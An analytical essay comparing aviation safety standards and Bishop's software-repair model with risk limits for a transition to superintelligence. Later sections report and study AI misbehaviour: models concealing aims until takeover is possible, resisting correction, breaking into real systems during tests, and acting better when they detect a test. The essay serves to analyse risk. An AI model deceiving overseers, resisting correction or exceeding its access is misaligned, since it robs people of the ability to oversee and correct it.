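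Both methods are defensible for aircraft. MathPages points out that averaging keeps the number of accidents per hour of travel constant across the industry, which is roughly what matters for deaths per passenger-mile. The FAA's exception protects the people on a particular takeoff. For a transition to superintelligence, averaging gives absurd results because the "flight" that follows might be extremely long. An aircraft that stayed up for 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years, could have a 10% chance of crashing at takeoff and still average a one-in-a-billion chance of crashing per hour.

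The FAA follows the same logic in its list of probabilities that manufacturers may assume without further proof. It lists the probabilities of rejected takeoffs (1.5 in 10,000 flights) and go-arounds, in which the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away (7 in 10,000), only per flight. It lists the probability of cargo compartment fires, which can start at any time, both per flight and per flight hour.

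Measuring risk per takeoff instead of per flight hour doesn't change the fact that it accumulates over many flights. If the illustrative fleet's flights last two hours each, it makes 25 million takeoffs. At a risk of one in a billion per takeoff, the fleet has a 2.5% chance of losing an aircraft to that failure condition.

### Russell's multiple

Russell claims that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, but simply dividing the company heads' estimates in Whitworth's interview by Russell's limits for extinction gives a factor of ten million to 250 million.

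His figures do follow if we spread a 10% risk evenly over a century:

| Period for the 10% | Risk per year | Multiple of one in 100 million | Multiple of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | 10 million | 100 million |
| Ten years | 1% | 1 million | 10 million |
| A century | 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 million |

The last row matches Russell's range exactly, but the interview does not show how he obtained it. Other assumptions would give the same range, such as a 0.1% chance of extinction with no time period specified.

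Russell got a different answer in a podcast released the same month, The Diary Of A CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). He settled on a limit of one in 100 million per year, compared it with the company heads' figure of 25%, and concluded that they were "off by a factor of multiple millions". Dividing 25% by one in 100 million gives 25 million, which is 25 to 250 times the multiple in the newspaper.

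This time the calculation is shown. It divides a probability with no time period by a yearly rate, so the result is a number of years rather than a pure multiple. A risk held at Russell's limit would take about 25 million years to add up to 25% (29 million with the exact formula). This is different from saying that AI is 25 million times too dangerous.

Russell said on the podcast that society accepts a one in a million chance of a meltdown per year and that some plants get down to one in ten million. The meltdown figure he gave Whitworth as acceptable therefore appears to be what he thinks the best plants achieve. He placed his limit for extinction between that figure and the background risk from giant asteroids.

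Russell would ask AI companies to prove that the risk of extinction or loss of control is below one in 100 million per year. For a single transition, this limit is ambiguous until someone specifies the period it covers. If the whole risk falls in the year of the transition, the probability of catastrophe must be below one in 100 million. If a company may spread the risk over a century, an estimate of one in a million would be acceptable, even though it is 100 times the single-year limit.

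Russell's conclusion that the company heads' risk estimates exceed his limit holds for any reasonable choice of period. A 10% risk would have to be spread over ten million years to fall to one in 100 million per year. However, how many times larger than the limit the estimates are depends on the period chosen.

### Step risk and state risk

Russell's comparison goes wrong because it mixes two kinds of risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called *step risk* and *state risk* in *Superintelligence* (2014). A step risk comes from making a change, while a state risk comes from being in a situation and accumulates for as long as the situation lasts. Toby Ord draws the same distinction in *The Precipice* (2020) but calls step risk "transition risk."

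Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could happen. That gives people a reason to deal with such risks early. A step risk does not generally depend on how long the step takes, so there is no general reason to hurry or delay the step.

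*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of superintelligence as a step risk. The total risk to humanity would rise sharply soon after its creation and then probably stop rising, because either the catastrophe would have happened or the superintelligence could prevent all further ones. The second possibility is a hopeful assumption that needs separate support.

In Gan's model of AI risk, state risk builds up each month that an AI system of a given capability is in use, because the longer it runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk builds up with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger system. Slowing down adds months of state risk but doesn't change the step risk. A pause adds no step risk while it lasts, but systems already in use still add state risk.

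In Gan's analysis, going slower does not by itself make a step safer. Gan accounts for safety research separately, and extra time helps if researchers use it to learn something that protects later models.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) leaves open how the speed of development affects total risk. It assumes that the yearly risk from developing technology is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, developing twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk is unchanged. If ζ is greater than 1, simultaneous experiments are riskier than the same experiments in sequence, and faster development raises the total risk unless it also leads people to take more precautions.

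We can now write down the total risk. Let p be the step risk of the transition and h the yearly state risk afterwards. To survive, humanity has to get through the transition, with probability 1 − p, and then through every year that follows. Hence:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p) exp(−∫h dt)

The integral adds up h over the years, even if h changes. If h stays constant for T years, the integral is hT, as in the formula for a constant failure rate.

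Suppose p is 10% and h is one in 10,000 per year. The total risk is 10.9% after a century, nearly all of it from the transition. After 10,000 years it is 67%, most of it from the state risk. If engineers reduced p to one in a million without changing h, the risk over a century would fall to 1%, but the risk over 10,000 years would still be 63%.

A failure rate per hour or per year, such as one from aviation, can help to judge h, the ongoing risk once superintelligence exists. The one-time risk of the transition, p, is a probability per event. To use the rate for p, someone must first choose an exposure, which is the number of hours or years to which the rate applies.

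Gan reports that the AI Futures Project has suggested capping the existential risk that each leading company may incur during the transition, for example at 1% per month. Over a year, that rate gives a cumulative probability of 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%. A full-speed transition of 18 months would give 16%, and one of 30 months would give 26%. Because the cap applies to each company separately, the total could be higher if several companies develop superintelligence at once.

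A company might stay well below the cap for most of that time. In one of Gan's scenarios, a company obeys a similar monthly cap throughout and ends with a total risk of 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. These numbers are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements about how dangerous AI is, and Gan does not present them as measurements. But the scenario shows that a company can obey a monthly cap throughout a transition and still reach a total risk that few engineers would accept.

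### Why a yearly figure for the transition misleads

Any probability over a stated period can be turned into a constant yearly rate:

λ = −ln(1 − P)/T

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within the next decade becomes a little over 1% per year. The misreading that put the deadline at 2030, about four years away, would make it 2.6% per year. The 30% within five years that Gowers mentions becomes about 7% per year.

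These conversions are harmless as long as nobody applies the yearly rate to another period. If Hubinger's risk continued at just over 1% per year, the cumulative risk would reach 65% after a century, but nothing Hubinger wrote implies that. If superintelligence arrived in 2031 and the transition went well, the following decades would not each add another 10% risk of the same event.

A yearly figure also combines the danger of the transition with a forecast of when it will happen. If the step risk is 10% and the transition is certain to come within 20 years, with each year equally likely, the risk averages 0.5% per year. If progress then slows and forecasters extend the range to 40 years, the average falls to 0.25%. A government that tracked only the yearly figure would think the risk had halved, even though the step risk is still 10%.

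Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, avoided this by keeping separate estimates for ten years, for 50 years and per event. He based them on past cases that might give a starting estimate of the risk from AI, such as species driven to extinction by more intelligent ones, threatening inventions, and defective products. Some of these risks make sense as yearly rates, while others make more sense per event, such as the chance that a new invention ever causes a disaster. He called the choice among the estimates "a bit of a judgment call".

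His starting estimates for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six. Much of that spread comes from the choice of comparison, since it is far from clear whether superintelligence is more like a car recall or the arrival of humans on a continent full of large animals. Keeping the units separate keeps readers from mistaking a difference in time periods for a disagreement about danger, but it does not narrow the range.

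### Whether the later risk falls

Even a perfectly safe transition would not guarantee a long future, because survival also depends on the yearly risk h. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the chance of surviving forever as exp(−X), where X is the sum of all future yearly risk. This chance is above zero only if X is finite. If h stays at any constant level above zero, X grows without limit and humanity eventually dies out.

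Indefinite survival is possible only if h falls fast enough for the yearly risks to have a finite sum. Suppose they add up to 0.1 over the first century and halve with each century after that. They sum to 0.2, which leaves an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. If instead they fall to a half of the first century's level, then a third, then a quarter, the sum grows without limit. The risk would build up slowly, reaching about 62% after 10,000 centuries, but it would keep rising toward 100%.

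The philosopher David Thorstad has stressed the difference between risk per century and cumulative risk. A risk that seems modest for one century leaves almost no chance of a very long future if it continues every century. At a risk of 10% per century, humanity can expect to survive about nine more centuries. To have even a one in a million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the average risk below about 1.4 in a million per century.

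Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year is one in a million per century, so it just meets this requirement. At that rate, humanity would have about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving a billion years. That chance is low, but it covers a very long period, and the limit makes much better sense as a standard for h than for p.

Thorstad uses this arithmetic against people who think that reducing extinction risk now has astronomical value. Their argument depends on a very long future, which requires a "time of perils", a period of high risk that may include the transition to superintelligence, after which the risk drops and stays very low. He doubts that the risk will drop in this way.

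The main economic argument that the risk will fall is that people spend more on safety as they get richer. In a 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner modelled a society that first accepts more risk for the sake of growth and later pays to reduce it. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers this the best argument for a time of perils but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, when new technology is a more plausible source of the worst dangers. The 2025 version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner makes the risk depend directly on technology, which answers part of the objection. But its more reassuring results still depend on a planner who chooses the best level of safety spending, and it is not clear who that would be.

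*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes cases in which the risk rises over time. In a world run by advanced AI where nobody works to reduce existential risk, the yearly risk h rises with the logarithm of consumption, so it rises linearly if consumption grows exponentially. In another version, h levels off. Both lead to eventual extinction, because even a yearly risk that levels off above zero adds up without limit.

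Each of these models shows what would follow from an assumption about h, not from a measurement of it. A superintelligence that prevented wars, pandemics and rival AI systems could bring h close to zero, and a successful transition would then be a good reason to expect a long future. But if people have to keep control of something more capable than themselves year after year, the transition begins a new state risk.

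### Two aeroplanes

Writers often ask whether you would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. The Axios story about Boeing's head of safety is a version of this question. The question compares one per-event probability with another, so nobody needs to choose an exposure or a period.

With ten fatal accidents in 40 million airline flights, the chance of a fatal accident is about one in four million per flight, so a 10% risk is 400,000 times higher. This falls within Russell's range of 100,000 to a million, though he presumably derived his range differently.

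A 10% chance of a crash may sound horrifying partly because people imagine an airline rather than a single flight. If one in ten of an airline's flights crashed, most people who flew with it every week would be dead within two months. The transition to superintelligence is closer to a single flight, where the total risk is 10%. Most people would still refuse to board, at least if they had a safer way to travel. The harder case is when they can't refuse because someone else decides to take off with everyone on board. Whether the risk is justified then depends on the alternatives, and converting the rate into a probability correctly doesn't settle that.

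The question also assumes that the feared outcome is as final as a crash, which is fair for Hubinger's estimate but less so for Amodei's.

Russell's plane, which takes off and never lands, has both a step risk p from the takeoff and a state risk h during the flight. Two people can agree with Russell but disagree about what engineers should do, because one fears only the takeoff and the other only the endless flight.

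Aviation's limits are weak for such a flight. For anything that runs continuously, a limit of one in a billion per hour is almost 900 times looser than one in 100 million per year, even though the number is ten times smaller, because a year has 8,766 hours. A plane with a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have an 8.4% chance of a catastrophic failure in its first century aloft and would last about 1,100 years on average.

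Even this is too optimistic, because real aircraft meet the limit partly through inspections and repairs. In the FAA's example, a working part has a backup that can fail unnoticed. With a check every ten hours, the chance that the backup has already failed is at most one in 100,000. After a year in the air without a check, it is about 0.9%. If the working part is still running at that point, the pair is almost 900 times more likely to fail in the next hour than the example allows, so h would rise on a plane that could never be inspected.

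Russell told The Diary Of A CEO that the question was how to "retain power forever over entities more powerful than yourself". If that is right, people on the endless flight would need ways to check and repair the system while it ran, and the system would have to allow them to. The analogy may still overstate the risk during the flight, because an aeroplane wears out, whereas a superintelligence that aimed to be safe could find and fix its own faults, so the failure rate h might fall with time. But it would first have to survive the takeoff with the right aims, and a failure rate per flight hour does not measure the chance of that.

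## Whether there is only one trial, and what learning from failure adds

Flying is far safer than it once was. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that, worldwide, about one airliner boarding in 350,000 ended in the passenger's death from 1968 to 1977. The risk fell to one in 7.9 million from 2008 to 2017 and one in 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022, a 39-fold improvement in about half a century.

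Airlines could start with such a high rate because investigators and regulators learned from each accident, so the same fault rarely killed again. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, when the same software reacted to false sensor readings. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. Regulators grounded the fleet after the second crash, and Boeing changed the software.

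Early passengers on a new aircraft design therefore bear a risk that later passengers avoid. If the transition to superintelligence ends in extinction, no one will be left to benefit from what the failure taught.

### Why the initial failure rate may not matter

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, describes this pattern mathematically. Bishop, who works on software reliability at City, University of London, wanted to explain why aircraft software fails far less often than anyone can demonstrate in advance. Testing can usually show no better than one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 hours. If every airliner had a hundred critical systems that each failed catastrophically once in 10,000 hours, the world's jets would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. At the time, they had about 40 accidents a year from all causes.

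His explanation needs three quantities:

- N, the number of dangerous faults in the software
- p_fix, the chance that engineers diagnose and correctly repair a fault after it causes a failure
- p_acc, the chance that a dangerous failure becomes an accident, despite the backups and the pilot

Given enough flying, a fault will cause a first failure. It causes a second only if the repair didn't work, which has a probability of 1 − p_fix, and a third only if two repairs didn't work. Adding up this series gives an average of 1/p_fix failures per fault. For N faults:

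expected accidents over the life of the fleet ≤ N × p_acc / p_fix

The formula does not contain a failure rate. A fault that appears every thousand hours and one that appears every hundred thousand hours cause the same number of failures before engineers remove them, but the more frequent one causes them sooner. This is strictly true only if the fleet is grounded during each repair.

In Bishop's example, the software has one dangerous fault, engineers have a 10% chance of fixing it after each failure, and one failure in a thousand becomes an accident. The expected totals over the fleet's whole life are ten failures and 0.01 accidents, however large the fleet grows. If the fleet keeps flying during three-month repairs, those figures roughly double. The table shows his results over five years with three-month repairs.

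| Initial failure rate, per hour | Accidents per hour without repairs | Accidents per hour with repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.8 × 10⁻⁹ |

Without repairs, a hundredfold difference in the initial rate makes a hundredfold difference in accidents. With repairs it makes about a fourfold difference. (The last column looks too low by a factor of two, because Bishop's own formula gives the fleet about 8 million flight hours and he divides by 16 million, but this affects every row equally.)

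The argument also covers mistakes in the specification, which tests tend to miss, if N includes them. Regulators do not accept the argument as a basis for certification. The low figure is an average over the life of the fleet, and the first passengers might face a risk a hundred times higher than the aviation limit. In *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508* (2016), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Bishop reduced the argument to three conditions: a fallback prevents disaster, dangerous faults are few, and engineers usually fix the ones they find.

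### What an irreversible failure removes

Bishop assumes that after every failure, including an accident, somebody remains to look for the cause and a fleet remains to benefit from the repair. An irreversible catastrophe removes that premise. We can adapt the model by supposing that the first accident ends everything. Each dangerous failure then leads to catastrophe, to a successful repair, or to neither, in which case the fault is still there and will cause another failure. For a single fault, the chance that catastrophe comes before repair is:

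P = p_acc / (p_acc + (1 − p_acc) × p_fix)

With Bishop's numbers, P is about 1%, almost the same as before. If one dangerous failure in ten were catastrophic, P would be 53%. If every dangerous failure were catastrophic, P would be 100%, and the engineers' skill at repairs would make no difference.

Even if some failures are irreversible, people can therefore still reach safety by learning from failures and making repairs, provided that nearly all dangerous failures are survivable and each has a fair chance of leading to a repair that works. The failure rate still does not appear in the formula, so making the fault show up less often would only postpone the outcome. The debate about superintelligence is largely about whether p_acc is low and p_fix is high, though few participants put it that way.

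### The argument for a first critical try

The best-known case that they are not is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence with anything like present methods. He argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", for roughly these reasons:

1. At some point an AI system will be capable enough to kill everyone.
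2. If that system is misaligned, it will do so, and nobody will be left to correct the mistake.
3. Developers can therefore learn only from systems too weak to kill everyone.
4. Dangerous systems will differ from weak ones in ways that matter, so methods that worked on weak systems may fail.
5. Developers cannot avoid the attempt by building only weak systems, because somebody else will build a strong one. Yudkowsky guesses that five other groups could destroy the world within two years of the leader being able to.

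The methods must therefore work the first time on a kind of system that nobody has safely tested, and before a competitor builds one. Yudkowsky doesn't think the problem is impossible. He expects that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Yudkowsky's main example is deception, since an AI that can fool its developers poses problems that a less capable one does not. He reasons that if deception is about average in how early it appears, then around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it. This is a guess, because nobody has observed the order in which these problems appear. In Bishop's terms, the worry is that some of the N faults cause no failures until p_acc is close to one.

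The premises also don't specify how much time there is for learning. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts that human-level AI will lead quickly to superintelligence, and cites Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. A short interval between the two would limit how much people could fix, even if weak systems failed in informative ways.

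Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, May 2026) restates it at length, using two spacecraft as examples. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further corrections. Mars Observer stopped communicating in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted, which ground tests had not reproduced.

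The Viking failure is the more troubling example for anyone relying on repair, because it disabled the means of repair. Bishop treats p_fix as a constant, but a superintelligence that resisted correction would reduce it towards zero.

These examples show that single attempts are hard to get right, but not how likely a particular attempt is to fail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) with a bottle of water. Your first sip is a critical try at not being poisoned, but hardly anyone needs to worry about it. He adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising under conditions that are similar enough and much less dangerous. Yudkowsky's conclusion needs the further claim that AI developers cannot do this well enough.

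### Learning before the critical try

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) accepts that there will be a first critical try but expects developers to learn a lot beforehand from experiments and trial and error. He sees no reason for a sudden jump from weak systems to strong ones, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. He adds that researchers can study deception before any AI is good enough at it to be dangerous. Solving it would let them go on to study later problems, which they would otherwise never see. He also expects AI to speed up alignment research well before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous.

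Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that continuous progress gives people "more than one chance to get it right". He expects failures to get larger with each generation of models, so that a tendency to pursue hidden goals would be visible long before it could kill everyone. If things still go wrong, he thinks people will have missed many chances to prevent it.

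*More Was Possible*, Collier's 2025 review of the same book, gives an example of a repair that worked. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, declared its love for a journalist and turned hostile when he didn't leave his wife. Developers found ways to prevent this, and by 2025 such outbursts were extremely rare in ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users. Collier does not expect the same techniques to work on much more capable systems. She objects that the book never justifies the sudden leap in capability that she thinks its certainty depends on. Yudkowsky told her that his argument does not depend on such a leap.

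Some developers plan to learn from failure. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes that developers of early AGI give top priority to safeguards that let them notice and correct a misaligned model, even if they cannot prevent misalignment. The aim is to raise p_fix while p_acc is still low, which makes sense if the first misaligned models are weak enough to catch.

How well AI developers can fix problems is partly testable. A commenter on Barak's review wanted developers to first get current models to almost never delete whole codebases, lie in their reasoning or worsen users' psychosis, since developers say they can control these problems. This seems a reasonable test, because an airline regulator would not be impressed by a manufacturer whose repairs made a fault less common but never eliminated it.

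Christiano concedes that developers can build valuable products without solving alignment, and that ordinary commercial failure therefore won't force them to solve it before it is too late. An airline whose aircraft keep crashing loses its passengers, but an AI company could fix each embarrassing behaviour as it arose without fixing the underlying fault. In Bishop's model, this would look like a successful repair until the fault caused another failure in a more capable system.

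### Whether the lessons still hold when an AI could win

Yudkowsky replied to Barak that gradual progress does not help with the step that matters, which is from failures people can observe to one that "kills the observer". He argued that lessons learned before that step have to hold after it, whether the transition takes a day or ten years.

The change is partly in the AI's incentive. A system that cannot take control gains nothing by trying, so developers cannot tell from its good behaviour whether it would try if it could succeed. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky compares this with lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. Someone who planned to steal the billion would also repay the ten dollars.

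Barak finds it implausible that AI would behave this way through many generations, because a model would have to hide its aims perfectly while still failing at other tasks, and care about nothing except an eventual takeover that only a later model could carry out. A commenter on his review described a case that assumes less, in which models above some capability level can reliably hide their intentions, but a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the scheming models too weak to hide. Their methods would have to work on far more capable models, and schemers that get caught may differ in important ways from those that don't.

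Neither side has shown how large that gap is. Barak's scenario depends on intermediate models showing visible signs of misalignment, and the less optimistic scenario depends on a long period without such signs. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 post wrote that both sides agree that experiments teach something but disagree about how much of it carries over. Historical analogies cannot determine that amount. Developers could measure part of it by recording how often a fix for one generation of models still works on the next. But even a perfect record would come from models that could not have taken over, so it would not show whether the fixes still work when a model can take over and its incentives change.

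### The 2026 incidents as precursors

Events in 2026 gave both sides some evidence. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during such tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic wrote that testers had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

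Barak predicted roughly this kind of failure, one that caused harm but stopped well short of disaster and that people could learn from. Developers learned that they need to check that a test environment is really isolated, and that telling a model it is in a simulation can make it more likely to attack a real target. They also found a fault in how models use evidence about where they are, which they can try to correct through training.

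It is harder to tell whether such a repair has worked. The UK AI Security Institute replayed a separate incident of its own, in which a model had attacked a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer models attacked less often, but their outputs more often described the situation as a test. The improvement could mean that the models are safer, or that they behave better when they identify a situation as a test.

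A lack of serious harm is also weak evidence of safety. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Seals in the booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Feynman called this erosion a warning, and said surviving it did not guarantee that the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood it.

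Engineers can estimate p_acc for aircraft by comparing the number of dangerous failures with the number of accidents. The 2026 incidents cannot provide such an estimate for a global catastrophe, because none of the models involved could have caused one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities. The incidents also provide little evidence about deliberate deception, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and a model that successfully concealed its intentions would not have appeared among them.

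Lessons also have to reach the people who need them. Gowers admits that he began writing about extinction risk before looking closely at the Hugging Face incident, and only later learned how disturbing parts of it were. In aviation, regulators can order every airline to make a repair, so the fix does not depend on each airline learning of the failure by itself.

### Several critical tries

There may be several critical tries, though the argument so far has assumed only one. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 post, someone defined a critical try as an attempt that is likely to prevent any further attempts if it fails. Several companies could each make such an attempt, and one company could make another with each new generation of models. Carlsmith also notes that surviving the first critical try does not rule out another with a more powerful system.

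If attempt i has probability pᵢ of ending in catastrophe, independently of the others, the total risk is:

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the chances of surviving each attempt. Five independent attempts with a 1% risk each give a total risk of 4.9%, and twenty give 18%. To keep the total at 1%, the risk of each attempt must stay below about 0.2% for five attempts, or about 0.05% for twenty. A government that wants to limit the total risk therefore has to divide that limit among the attempts, much as space agencies have divided a risk budget among missions.

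If the attempts never stop, no fixed limit on the risk of each attempt is strict enough. As with yearly risk, the risks have to fall fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the first attempt has a 1% risk and the later ones have a quarter of that, then a ninth, then a sixteenth, and so on, the total never exceeds about 1.6%.

#### When developers share methods

Independence is a questionable assumption, because AI companies train their models in similar ways, hire from one another and read the same research. If one company's alignment method has a hidden flaw, the others' may have it too.

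Suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone's method is flawed. If it is, each attempt has a 10% chance of catastrophe; otherwise, every attempt is safe. The risk of any one attempt, judged beforehand, is still 1%. The table compares this case with one in which attempts are completely independent and one in which the flaw, if present, makes the first attempt certain to fail.

| Relation between attempts, each with a 1% risk | Total risk, 5 attempts | Total risk, 20 attempts | Limit per attempt for a 1% total over 20 |
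|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.9% | 18% | 0.05% |
| Partly shared flaw, as in the example | 4.1% | 8.8% | 0.11% |
| Fully shared flaw | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Sharing methods lowers the total risk here because a safe first attempt makes the others more likely to be safe too. If all twenty attempts share the same flaws, they succeed or fail together, so the risk limit for one attempt can be as high as the limit for the whole series. Relying on this would be rash, because a new generation of models can have flaws that earlier ones lacked, and a company that sees its rivals survive may take less care.

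Correlation has the opposite effect when each AI system is supposed to protect people from the others. Suppose two systems each have a 1% chance of being misaligned, and catastrophe happens only if both are. The risk is 0.01% if the two chances are independent, but 1% if any flaw that misaligns one system also misaligns the other. The FAA's studies of failures with a common cause address the same problem in aircraft.

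In Carlsmith's analysis, each AI that could take over alone is a separate critical try. If no AI could do it alone but a group could by coordinating, the group is one critical try, and the risk depends on whether they would all join in. Carlsmith also considers AIs that seek power without coordinating. If they all do so within days, people may be unable to respond, but if their attempts are six months apart, people have time to deal with one before the next begins. In that last case Bishop's argument applies again, at least as long as the people in charge can still make repairs.

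#### When the first success ends the series

In *AGI Ruin*, success means using an aligned AI to do something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a misaligned one. If that worked, there would be only one critical try, and the limit on its probability of failure could equal the total risk that people were willing to accept. The relevant probability would be that of the first developer to get there, which may well be the one that spent the least time on safety.

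Christiano rejects the idea that a single act has to end the danger. He expects aligned systems to reduce it bit by bit, by advancing alignment research and by demonstrating the risk convincingly. The attempts would then continue for a while, with some chance after each success that the series ends. If each attempt has a risk p and each success ends the series with probability s, the total risk is:

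P = p / (p + (1 − p) × s)

This is the formula for a fault that may be fatal before anyone repairs it, with s in place of p_fix. At a risk of 1% per attempt, the total risk is 1% if a success always ends the series, 2% if it does so half the time, and 9% if it does so one time in ten. To keep the total at 1% in that last case, the risk per attempt would have to stay below about 0.1%.

All these limits assume that people know which attempts are critical. Carlsmith warns that they may not recognise the first one when it happens, since a company could unknowingly train a model that is able to take over. A regulator would then have to apply the limit to every model that might be capable enough, including many that turn out not to be.

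## Random failures, design errors and the probability of a single case

An aircraft's hydraulic pump can wear out, or an engineer can specify the wrong pump. Wear is a *random failure*. Nobody knows which pump will fail next, but a manufacturer with thousands of pumps in service can count how many fail per million hours. The wrong specification is a *design error*, a mistake in requirements, design or implementation that is present in every copy of a system. It has no failure rate of this kind because the engineer made the mistake once, before any of the pumps entered service.

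Engineers mainly multiply rates of random failure to show that an aircraft meets the limit of one in a billion per flight hour. How far that method applies to superintelligence depends on which kind of failure would cause a catastrophe.

### How aircraft certification handles design errors

Under the FAA's definitions, an error can cause a failure but is not itself a failure. Engineers can look for errors in simple equipment by testing everything it can do, but this is infeasible for most software. A program that reads ten sensors, each with a thousand possible values, has 10³⁰ possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 30 trillion years.

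For complex systems the FAA therefore accepts *development assurance*, a planned set of checks meant to give adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. The worse the consequences of an error, the more rigorous the checks have to be. The industry's standard for aircraft software, DO-178, has five levels:

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives to meet | Of these, checked by someone independent | What the tests must exercise |
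|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | 30 | every condition within every decision, shown to matter by itself |
| B | hazardous | 69 | 18 | every decision, both ways |
| C | major | 62 | 5 | every statement |
| D | minor | 26 | 2 | no coverage requirement |
| E | none | 0 | 0 | nothing |

The objectives include writing down what the software must do, reviewing the design and code against those requirements, and testing the result. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires an independent check for many more of its objectives.

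DO-178 states explicitly that meeting Level A does not entitle a manufacturer to claim a failure rate for the software. When engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure condition, they include failure rates for sensors, wiring and computers, but normally not for mistakes in the program. A backup computer does not protect against such a mistake if it runs the same program.

The safety record of aircraft software suggests that development assurance works, but the FAA is in effect relying on good practice without a number for how much it helps. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) point out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that engineers usually know very little about how much such methods improve software on average, and generally nothing about how much they have improved a particular system.

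### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 show how a design error can get past both the calculations and the checks. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

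Boeing considered the possibility that MCAS would activate by mistake. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, Boeing rated this failure "major", two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Boeing had pilots try this in a simulator, but simulated only the tail's movement, not the false sensor reading that caused it in the real flights. That reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes.

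The rating also determined how thoroughly Boeing looked for causes. KNKT, the Indonesian agency that investigated the Lion Air crash, found that conditions rated "major" did not require the detailed analyses that could have revealed the dependence on one sensor. Boeing had calculated the probability of losing one sensor while the other gave false readings. It treated these failures as independent and put the probability of both below even the limit for catastrophic failures, but a false reading from one sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

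A rough calculation shows that the numbers helped little. The MAX fleet had made about 500,000 flights when regulators grounded it, or 1.25 million flight hours at two and a half hours per flight. False readings are known to have activated MCAS on three of those flights: the two that crashed and the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, whose crew switched off the automatic trim and landed safely.

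| | Observed rate | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False activation, rated "major" | 3 in 1.25 million hours, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | about four times better than the limit |
| Crash after false activation | 2 in 1.25 million hours, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | about 1,600 times worse than the limit |

Three events are too few to give a precise rate, but they are consistent with equipment that failed no more often than Boeing's rating allowed. The mistake was in the rating. The FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue when it reviewed the aircraft for its return to service.

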